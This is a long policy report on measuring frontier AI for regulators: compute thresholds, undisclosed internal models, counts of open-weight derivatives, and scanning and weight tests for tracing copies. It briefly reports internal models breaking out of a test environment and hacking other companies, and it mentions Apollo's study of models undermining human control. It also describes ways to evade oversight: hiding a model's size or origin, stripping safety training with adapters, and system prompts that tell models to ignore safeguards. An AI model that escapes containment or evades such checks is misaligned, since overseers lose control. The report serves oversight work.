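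Kaplan's statement covers one company, so it can't establish a worldwide count. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, those rivals may have passed 10^26 FLOP more often. But if a leading developer passed it only a few times in 2026, a total of 30 by January looks high, and a number closer to Epoch's conservative figure of 10 is more plausible.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker marker

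Outside estimates are often too high because algorithms improve. The benchmark method assumes that a model with a given score needed about as much compute as earlier models with that score. Once developers learn to reach the same score with less compute, the method's estimates are too high. For this reason, Epoch's researchers did not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

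The same progress weakens any fixed threshold. Nesov guesses that techniques which became available in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, so a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP before would take 10^26. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. In little more than two years, an equally capable model would fall below even the EU's threshold.

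Nobody outside the companies knows the real rate. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute and more spending on data, but this is one researcher's guess. The best evidence is confidential. METR saw internal material on how fast research at Anthropic was speeding up for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers catch up.

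Even a known rate of efficiency improvement would not apply to every developer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, the mixture-of-experts design makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. If a regulator lowered the threshold in proportion to the gain that frontier companies report, it would therefore include some smaller models whose efficiency had improved far less.

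Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', which makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

A lower threshold would also mean more work for officials. In Kumar and Manning's median estimates, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, about twice as many as would exceed 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators keep updating the threshold and combine it with other measures.

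Compute is still of some use for identifying powerful models. In his reply on LessWrong, Nesov argues that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that a developer with the newest techniques would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0. If so, a threshold at or below that figure would cover such a model today, though perhaps not in a year.

### Estimating a closed model's size from what it remembers

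Researchers can now learn something about a closed model's size without its developer's help. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts appear many times in the training data of almost every large model, and larger models memorize them better.

Nikolić took fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 such texts, and asked each model for the next word. Testing one model took 123,000 questions. A statistical method called principal component analysis then reduced each model's results to a single score, z. For 19 open-weight models of known size, all of which use every parameter for each token, the best fit was

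parameters ≈ 41.18 billion × e^(0.62z)

so each extra point of z means about 1.86 times as many parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. He therefore halves the estimate to get a cautious lower bound. A second test checks whether the model remembers the texts significantly better than a model of known size, and the higher of the two results becomes the bound.

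The lower bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models tested, but some were very loose. The bound was 86% of the true size for WizardLM-2 8x22B, but only about 11% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (111 billion parameters out of a trillion).

Nikolić then tested 21 closed models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest lower bound, at 433 billion parameters, while the bound for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 111 billion. The Claude model may not be larger, since GPT-5.4 could be another case like Xiaomi's. The method also works only if the tester can switch off a model's step-by-step reasoning, which ruled out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro. A developer who wanted to hide a model's size could train it to forget the famous texts.

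To estimate training compute from a model's size, an investigator also needs the number of training tokens and the share of parameters the model uses for each token. If Opus 4.6 has 433 billion parameters and uses them all, it passed 10^25 FLOP after about 3.8 trillion tokens, a quarter of what Meta used for Llama. If it uses a tenth of them, it would have needed 38 trillion. The memory test can't distinguish between these cases, so for now it can't show by itself that a model exceeds the threshold, though it can support an estimate made by other means.

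## How many models do companies hold without announcing them?

Nikolić's memory test and Epoch AI's benchmark method both work only on models that outsiders can query. Outsiders cannot query undisclosed models, so they learn about them from company statements, a few kinds of legally required reports, employees and invited evaluators.

### How undisclosed models arise

Every large model exists in private for a while. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the model's current weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint can run as a model of its own, though it is usually weaker than the final version. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 as well as the final release candidates, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

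After training a model, staff need weeks to prepare it for the public. The America First Policy Institute explains that they have to make sure the model refuses harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve its performance on important tasks. Employees can use the model in the meantime.

Companies also train experimental models that may never become products. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

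A developer might also keep a finished model for itself. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company has a strong reason to guard a system that speeds up its own research, so some important systems may never reach the public. This argument about incentives doesn't establish that any company has done so.

### Which of them should count?

Suppose a developer saves 50 checkpoints during one training run, makes three fine-tuned candidates from the last of them and plans to release the best. The developer has one undisclosed model if officials count training runs, three if they count candidates, and 53 if they count every set of weights, though that last figure mostly reflects how often the engineers save checkpoints.

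A more useful rule is to count a model separately if employees can use it for real work and its abilities clearly differ from those of the company's other models. All the checkpoints from one run would then count as one model, and a small experiment would not count. A model built only for the company's own research would also count.

Kwon and Casper (2026) found that some of the frontier AI regulations governments enacted or proposed in 2025 cover only external use, while others exempt research without making clear where research ends and everyday internal use begins. Even where a law covers internal use, it may be unclear which changes to a model create new duties.

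Models that have been announced but aren't generally available don't belong in the count. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists three from the first five months of 2026 that went only to selected organisations: GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics results from an unreleased model. This revealed that the model existed, so on a strict definition it was no longer undisclosed.

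### How far ahead are internal models?

In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute estimated that undisclosed models at the top companies had been about two months ahead of the public frontier early that year. The institute doesn't give a calculation, but its estimate is consistent with one well-documented case. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced.

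Adding the wait between announcement and release to the two months would exaggerate how long companies keep models secret, because the public already knows about a model once it is announced. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. On 26 June 2026, the company announced GPT-5.6 Sol but offered it only to customers whom the US government had cleared, according to Fortune (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

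A two-month lead can also represent more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026). At that rate, two months bring as much progress as four months did before. The America First Policy Institute says early access for selected partners is probably also widening the gap between what companies use and what the public can use.

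The institute also cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June 2026, the same month the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A reportedly leaked version of the department's letter named only those two models. If both reports are accurate, foreign employees could have used the stronger successor while the older models were still restricted.

### A developer that had released nothing

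Tracking releases cannot count the models of a developer that releases none. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped found, had never released a model when the America First Policy Institute wrote about it in July 2026. The institute says the US government therefore had no visibility into the company. The think tank IFP still lists it among seven leading US developers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines.

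Epoch AI's searches would miss any models Safe Superintelligence has. State law may not help much either, because SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks only from companies that earn more than $500 million a year, and a company without a product probably earns far less. The lack of releases is consistent with the company having one very capable model, several weaker ones or none that would count as powerful.

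### Three proposals for telling the government

The America First Policy Institute proposes that companies disclose any system, at any stage of development, that equals or beats the company's best result on the government's classified cyber tests. It offers three ways to do this:

- **Voluntary access.** Officials would extend the scheme under Executive Order 14409 to undisclosed models and get access as soon as a model reached the required score.
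- **Compulsory access.** The president would require top companies to submit such models to agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury.
- **Regular reports.** Companies would report their best internal capabilities, perhaps monthly, along with the compute they devote to undisclosed models and any security weaknesses. The president could make these reports compulsory or voluntary.

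Voluntary access would work only if the companies with the most to hide agreed to take part. Compulsory access would remove that problem, but companies would probably resist it. When OpenAI limited Sol to approved customers, it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to The Journal. OpenAI had already announced Sol, and compulsory access to unannounced models would go further.

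IFP wants companies to publish more about their internal models, including how much they outperform public ones, but opposes legally requiring this. It would limit compulsory public disclosure to risk management, and it accepts that some breakthroughs are too sensitive to publish. Confidential reports to the government would avoid part of that problem. Of the three proposals, they would also be the easiest to turn into a count of models, but only if companies had to list their models in each report, which IFP does not propose.

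The institute's trigger could also produce too many notifications. Once a training run passes the company's previous best score, every later checkpoint that improves on it could require another notification. Developers would have to test their models continually during training to know when to notify. A model with unusual biological abilities but ordinary cyber skills would not trigger a notification until officials built further tests, which the institute recommends doing later.

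### Reports and whistleblowers

Laws that require reports on internal use don't necessarily reveal individual models. IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its internal models had broken out of a test environment and hacked other companies. Two bills in Congress would require more. The FRONTIER Act would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal-only models that, without prompting, have shown they can substantially speed up AI research.

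An employee can reveal a model that no report mentions. The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool lets employees report such a model directly to a regulator, but many of the duties EU law places on companies depend on whether the model has been put on the EU market. Officials might therefore learn from a tip that a purely internal model exists but have no breach to investigate.

SB 53 protects employees who report activity that they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public. Having an unannounced model is usually legal and not necessarily dangerous, so an employee who revealed only that the model exists might not be protected.

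Employees may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with an outside safety group. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the firings could discourage others from sharing information with evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could redact non-public information about itself. Until it had approved such information for the report, it could also withdraw without the public finding out. A company's absence from such a report therefore doesn't show that it has no undisclosed models.

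METR now has much broader access at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so METR may learn more about a model's size than it can publish.

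OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks, and none has the job of listing the company's models. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, including during internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire is analysing models during training, and Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests.

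The terms also limit what the assessors can learn from staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors cannot access the company's Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who lacks prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

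*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about such models. This publication ban is the restriction that matters most for a count. The full report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

| Channel | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden | Who receives the result |
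|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summaries | Catastrophic risks from internal use | Names and number of models | California |
| EU whistleblower tool | Whatever the employee knows | Models that nobody reports | EU AI Office |
| US whistleblower protection | Dangers and legal violations | Lawful models that seem safe | Depends on whom the employee tells |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Architecture, redacted details | The public; no separate government report in the terms Reuters describes |
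| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, at least one internal-only | All results on internal-only models | The public; a board committee gets the full version |

Both companies link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. An evaluator with METR's access could probably also publish the number of unannounced models that company staff use, without revealing how any of them works.

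### An estimate for the frontier

Until somebody publishes the number of unannounced models, outsiders can estimate it by multiplying how often companies announce models by how long they hold each one before announcing it. A developer that announces one model a month and holds each for two months has two unannounced models at any time.

Digital Applied, a marketing company, counted more than 20 "production-grade" models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek in the first half of 2026. Its blog is a weak source, but the count gives a rough rate of 0.83 models per developer per month. Some of the models are smaller versions of others. Terra and Luna, for example, are smaller versions of Sol. The estimate therefore counts a third of the models as separate powerful models in the low case, half in the middle case and all in the high case.

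| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Models each announces per month | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Months held before announcement | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Models awaiting announcement | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Models with no planned release, per developer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total undisclosed models** | **2** | **9** | **42** |

The four developers are those in Digital Applied's count, the seven are IFP's leading US companies, and the 12 are the developers on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The delay of a month and a half is based on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held for at least roughly that long. The middle case assumes that companies hold models for as long as the America First Policy Institute's estimated lead, although a lead in capability may not equal the delay. The three-month delay and the figures for models with no planned release are guesses.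 Safe Superintelligence, one of the seven, announces nothing, but leaving it out of the models awaiting announcement would lower the middle total by less than one.

The low total is probably too low. The institute calls undisclosed models universal in the industry, and if each of the seven US companies has at least one, there are at least seven. The high total assumes that all 12 developers release models as often as four of the busiest, which is unlikely. A reasonable range is therefore about 7 to 40, with the true number more likely near the bottom. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about what counts as a separate model, because counting every release instead of a third of them triples the number awaiting announcement.

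## How many modified copies of open-weight models exist?

Open-weight models have hundreds of thousands of derivatives, whereas frontier companies probably hold a few dozen undisclosed models at most. Many of the derivatives are easy to find because their makers post them on Hugging Face, but it is much harder to work out how many differ from their base model in a way that matters to a government.

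### How people make derivatives

Fine-tuning can add skills to a model or remove its safeguards. A short run is often enough to make a model answer harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Such a run adds no new skills, but it lets people use ones the model already had.

Training an adapter takes less compute than full fine-tuning because the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra ones. In the most common kind, LoRA, a large table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million weights, while B and A with a width of 16 hold 262,144 in total, or 0.4% as many. The resulting file is small and works only with the base model, but it can change the model's behaviour nearly as much as full fine-tuning.

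Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, for example by averaging them. It needs no training and sometimes combines the models' skills. Compression, also called quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, but it usually makes the model somewhat less capable. Format conversion rewrites the same weights for different software. The most popular target is GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. Most GGUF files are also compressed. Compression and conversion add no abilities, but they let more people run the model.

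*hf derivatives monthly*, an undocumented table on Hugging Face, breaks down derivatives for the 20 organisations whose models people modify most. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, ranks first.

| Type of derivative | All 20 organisations | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 225,716 | 94,320 |
| Fine-tuned | 166,570 | 28,908 |
| Compressed | 25,655 | 9,564 |
| Merged | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 5,958 | 1,761 |
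| **Total** | **423,899** | **134,553** |

The zeros for merged models can't be right, because merging is common. The count of compressed models also looks too low. By August 2026 there were 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report Hugging Face published that month. That is three times the table's figure for all compressed Qwen models. The table is still useful because it shows the large share of adapters, which is easy to miss in a count of "models".

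### How Hugging Face records a parent

Each model page on Hugging Face has one field for the base model and another for the model's relation to it. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, a dataset of these records, lists Qwen2.5-32B as the parent of Alibaba's QwQ-32B and "finetune" as the relation. The uploader or the training software fills in the fields, so they can be empty or wrong. One upload from August 2026 lists a folder on somebody's own machine as its parent, so the link cannot be followed.

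None of the main censuses reports how often the parent model is unlisted or listed incorrectly. The best clue comes from Hugging Face's spring report (2026), which counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives but more than 200,000 models tagged with Qwen. If all the extra models are derivatives whose makers didn't name a parent, about 44% of the family has no parent listed. The true share is probably lower, because a model can carry a Qwen tag for other reasons, such as sharing its design.

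Records are incomplete even for popular models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, paid trained annotators to look up the parent models, sizes and training methods of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, because Hugging Face's data often lacked them. Only 23.6% of the models in their wider sample had a recorded size. Estimating missing sizes from file sizes raised the share with a recorded or estimated size to 98%.

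A correct record can also mislead, because it normally names only the immediate parent. Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives. Unsloth is a community account that republishes other developers' models, many of them Qwen models, in compressed or easily fine-tuned form. An investigator who checks only the immediate parent would credit those derivatives to Unsloth instead of the original developers.

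### The main censuses

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million models and links derivatives to their parents in family trees, which vary widely in size and shape. Two derivatives of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, so people seem to be making similar changes independently. From parent to derivative, model descriptions get shorter and more often come from templates, while licences tend to become more permissive, often in violation of the parent's terms. An official trying to trace a dangerous derivative will therefore often find little information on its page, and that information may be wrong.

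Longpre and colleagues studied use instead, based on Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, they kept the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads. These models had 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a much narrower group of about 1,500 language models from leading developers. It counts a derivative only if the recorded parent is one of those models and the derivative has more than five downloads. It excludes GGUF copies and similar re-uploads, but some spam remained in the data and caused a spike in June 2024. The count is more useful for showing which base models people choose than for estimating a total. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

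Hugging Face's August report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Developers had added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January, or roughly 6,000 a month. For comparison, monthly uploads of fine-tuned models from several leading developers peaked at nearly 6,000 in April 2025, according to a Stanford chart described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. By the end of November 2026 the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

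Alibaba's figure is about twice as high. It told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Hugging Face's number leaves out models distributed elsewhere, and that Alibaba has its own sharing site, ModelScope. But a looser definition of "derivative", such as any model with a Qwen tag, could explain most of the gap. If the number of tagged models grew as fast as the number with a recorded parent, it reached about 268,000 by August on Hugging Face alone.

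AI agents are also starting to inflate all these totals by uploading files themselves. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from a program that identified itself as an AI agent. A repository is a project page with its files, and the figure includes datasets and apps as well as models. An agent can upload a hundred trial versions in an afternoon, so a rising count does not necessarily mean that more people are modifying models.

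### Downloads are a poor guide to power

In August 2026, 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A government could realistically screen that many. But those downloads are mostly of small and old models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers for search engines, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months.

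Many of these downloads are automatic. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM, a program for running models, downloads an old Meta model whenever its developers test their code. To correct for this, the researchers sometimes count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. A regulator looking for powerful derivatives would do better to trace the descendants of the strongest base models than to rely on download counts.

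According to Hugging Face's spring report, the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The figure seems to come from Longpre and colleagues, but they attributed that share to the 2,875 models that appeared in the weekly top 200 at least once over five years.

The counts of models with at least 200 downloads also conflict. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 in 2025, but the August 2026 report puts 85.6% of 2.96 million repositories below 200 downloads, which leaves only 426,000. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, and Longpre and colleagues counted more strictly, so the two figures must be based on different definitions.

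### From three million repositories to a few thousand models

No census reports how many distinct, capable models are on Hugging Face, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

| Models remaining after each step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public model repositories | 2,960,000 | 2,960,000 | 2,960,000 | Measured |
| At least 200 downloads | 426,000 | 426,000 | 851,000 | Measured, but the sources conflict |
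| No conversions or compressed copies | 346,000 | 346,000 | 791,000 | Measured for Qwen, assumed for the rest |
| At least 10 billion parameters | 3,500 | 17,000 | 134,000 | Assumed |
| Built on a strong base model | 350 | 3,500 | 67,000 | Assumed |

The first cut is a substitute for removing duplicates, tests and abandoned uploads, which nobody has counted directly. It would also discard a dangerous derivative that only ten people had downloaded. In the low and middle cases, the next step removes 19% of the models, which is the share of GGUF conversions among Qwen derivatives. In the high case, it removes 7%, which is the share of compressed models among Qwen derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*.

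The only available figures on model size are shares of downloads. Models above 100 billion parameters get 1% of downloads and models above one billion get 17%, so the share for models above 10 billion must be between the two. The middle case uses 5%. All three cases assume that repositories are spread across sizes in the same way as downloads, which may be wrong. The last step keeps 10%, 20% or 50% of the models, and these shares are guesses. What counts as a strong base also depends on the test. 凤凰网 reports that the best open models nearly match closed ones on some coding tasks, but that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% on a test of scientific work, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

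Some evidence counts against the high total of 67,000. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, according to The AI Wire, so their derivatives are mostly of large models. None of the four is among the 20 organisations in *hf derivatives monthly*, where the lowest-ranked has 3,010 derivatives, so together they must have had fewer than about 12,000, including compressed copies. DeepSeek had another 7,439. Strong Qwen models would add to this, and the table probably dates from about May 2026, judging by its Qwen total. Even so, a few thousand capable models is more plausible than 67,000. Many of those would differ from their base only in tone, language or some narrow task.

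### Who can modify Kimi K3?

The largest open-weight models have few derivatives, partly because so few people have the hardware to modify them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. K3 solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so a derivative of K3 would start close to the frontier in coding. But K3's 2.8 trillion weights have to fit in memory, and they are far too large for the 80 gigabytes on a single H100 chip.

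| Task | Memory for K3 | H100s needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Run it at 2.9 bits per weight | 1.0 terabyte | 13 |
| Run it at 4 bits per weight | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| Run it at 16 bits per weight | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| Retrain all its weights | about 45 terabytes | 560 |

The figures in the first three rows are the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. The last row is based on 16 bytes per weight, which is typical for standard training because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the weights. Real systems need more memory because the text being processed also takes up space. Training an adapter takes only somewhat more memory than running the model, since the original weights don't change.

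A company or university with a few servers can run K3, and anyone with the money can rent the necessary chips by the hour. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) lists K3 as too large to self-host, which is true for almost everyone with a home computer. A compressed copy can also run slowly in the ordinary memory of a large server. The AI Wire notes that llama.cpp already has builds of models as large as K3.

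Hardware therefore limits some kinds of derivative much more than others. Converting K3 takes mainly disk space and time, and hudabey had posted a GGUF version within two days. Full retraining is realistic only for organisations with hundreds of chips. A government that wanted to know who could seriously alter K3 could start with a fairly short list of companies, laboratories and cloud customers. No such list is possible for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, which runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

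### Copies outside the public site

Hugging Face's public totals leave out private repositories, but the company knows how many it hosts and could give a government that number without revealing their contents. An investigator could count the models on ModelScope's public pages the same way as those on Hugging Face, but would then have to match the two lists, because developers often post a model on both sites.

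Companies also keep modified copies on their own servers. Composer, the model inside the coding tool Cursor, is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Cursor's customers use Composer without downloading its weights.

Individuals can do the same on a smaller scale by fine-tuning a model on a home computer and keeping it there. Nobody has measured how many such copies exist, and the number of uploads doesn't set an upper limit. Many people who experiment with a model probably never publish the result.

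### The EU's one-third rule

Few modified models are likely to enter official records under EU law. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, so is the new one, and its provider must notify the Commission. If the original's training compute is unknown, the cutoff is instead 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, a third of the threshold for each category.

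For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 10 million hours on an H100. A developer with 1,000 of these chips would need about 14 months to use that much. It would have to fine-tune all the weights on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. A fine-tuning run on a billion tokens would use 0.02% of that compute.

The rule is far easier to trigger with a weak model. If the original took 10^23 FLOP to train, the minimum for a general-purpose model, 64 H100s could do a third of that computation in about 15 days. So the first modifiers to become providers may be developers who heavily retrain small models, the models officials have least reason to worry about.

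Compressed, converted and merged models use little or no training compute, so they fall outside the rule, as do almost all adapters. That leaves the 166,570 fine-tuned models in the table of 20 organisations. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and there is no public figure for how many developers use far more. The number of models past the one-third mark would be about 17 if one fine-tuned model in 10,000 passed it, and about 170 if one in 1,000 did. Very few of these would be built on a systemic-risk model.

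The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first and more over time. The most likely to qualify are those made by companies like Cursor that build a commercial product on a large open model, because they have the money for long runs of reinforcement learning. Their derivatives are often missing from Hugging Face, so the Commission would have to learn about them from the companies. Someone who removes K3's safety training with a small adapter would not have to report it.

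## How can running copies be found and traced to their base model?

Investigators can find an unpublished derivative if its owner runs it on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. They then have to work out which base model it came from, because the owner can give it any name.

### Scanning the internet for model servers

Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, receives requests through a numbered channel called a port, normally port 11434. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. A scanner can find open Ollama servers by sending a short request to that port at one internet address after another. An open server replies with a list of its models and their abilities, such as interpreting images or operating other software.

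Over 293 days, apparently from March to December 2025, SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (addresses with an Ollama server) in 130 countries. Slightly over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), with the United States, Germany and France among the other leading countries. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2.

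Far fewer servers were running at any one time. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. The scans made about 24,700 observations a day, so they found at most that many hosts on an average day, a seventh of the headline total. The report also identifies 5,000 especially capable hosts that were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models each on average. That comes to about 7,800 copies running on those hosts at any moment.

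Changing addresses inflate the total. Home internet providers often give customers a new address, and a computer whose address changed every week would look like 42 hosts over 293 days. Depending on how the researchers classified them, between a third and just over half of the hosts were on telecom networks, which include home connections. Decoy servers, which security researchers set up to attract and study attackers, also inflate the total because they can list models they don't have. SentinelOne describes no correction for either problem.

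The scans also reveal little about powerful models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats used 4 bits per weight, which suits an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 needs at least 13 H100s, and an organisation that can afford them will usually put the server behind a firewall or a password. Many such organisations also use other software, which a scan for Ollama would miss. The scans therefore find mostly small models whose owners left the port open, sometimes by mistake.

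Some of these are still of interest to a government. At least 201 hosts used standard instructions that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that were exposed. They often couldn't tell who was responsible for a host, and for up to 19% of hosts they couldn't identify even the type of network.

### Comparing two sets of weights

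An investigator who has a model's weights can start with a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so recognising a modified copy requires a statistical test.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on how training begins. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights, which the developer first fills with random numbers. The order of the units is arbitrary, so two developers who start from different random numbers end up with units in unrelated orders. Fine-tuning changes each unit slightly but leaves it in place.

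To compare two models, the researchers pair each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once. They then measure how closely the pairs keep to the original order, with unit 1 matching unit 1, unit 2 matching unit 2 and so on. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the researchers can calculate the exact probability that chance alone would produce a match at least this good. This probability is the p-value. With ten units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 3.6 million comparisons. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units in each of its 32 layers, and the researchers combine the results from all the layers.

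Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10^-308, too small for the computer to store. The test connected one model to Llama 2 even after additional training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The EU begins to treat a modified copy as a new model at one-third. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

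As a harder check for false links, the researchers trained two very similar models, with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They compared them at four points in training with four different tests. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

An owner who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged but destroys the order the first test relies on. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test for models with two linked tables of weights in each layer. Both tables have to be shuffled in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test matches the two models' units once with each table and checks whether both give the same pairing. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama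 3.2 3B. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give exact p-values, but they behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares models using a similarity score that shuffling doesn't change. Compared with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995 and the heavily retrained CodeLlama scored 0.336, while seven independent models with the same design scored at most 0.0004. The score can't show which of two related models came first, and it can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same width.

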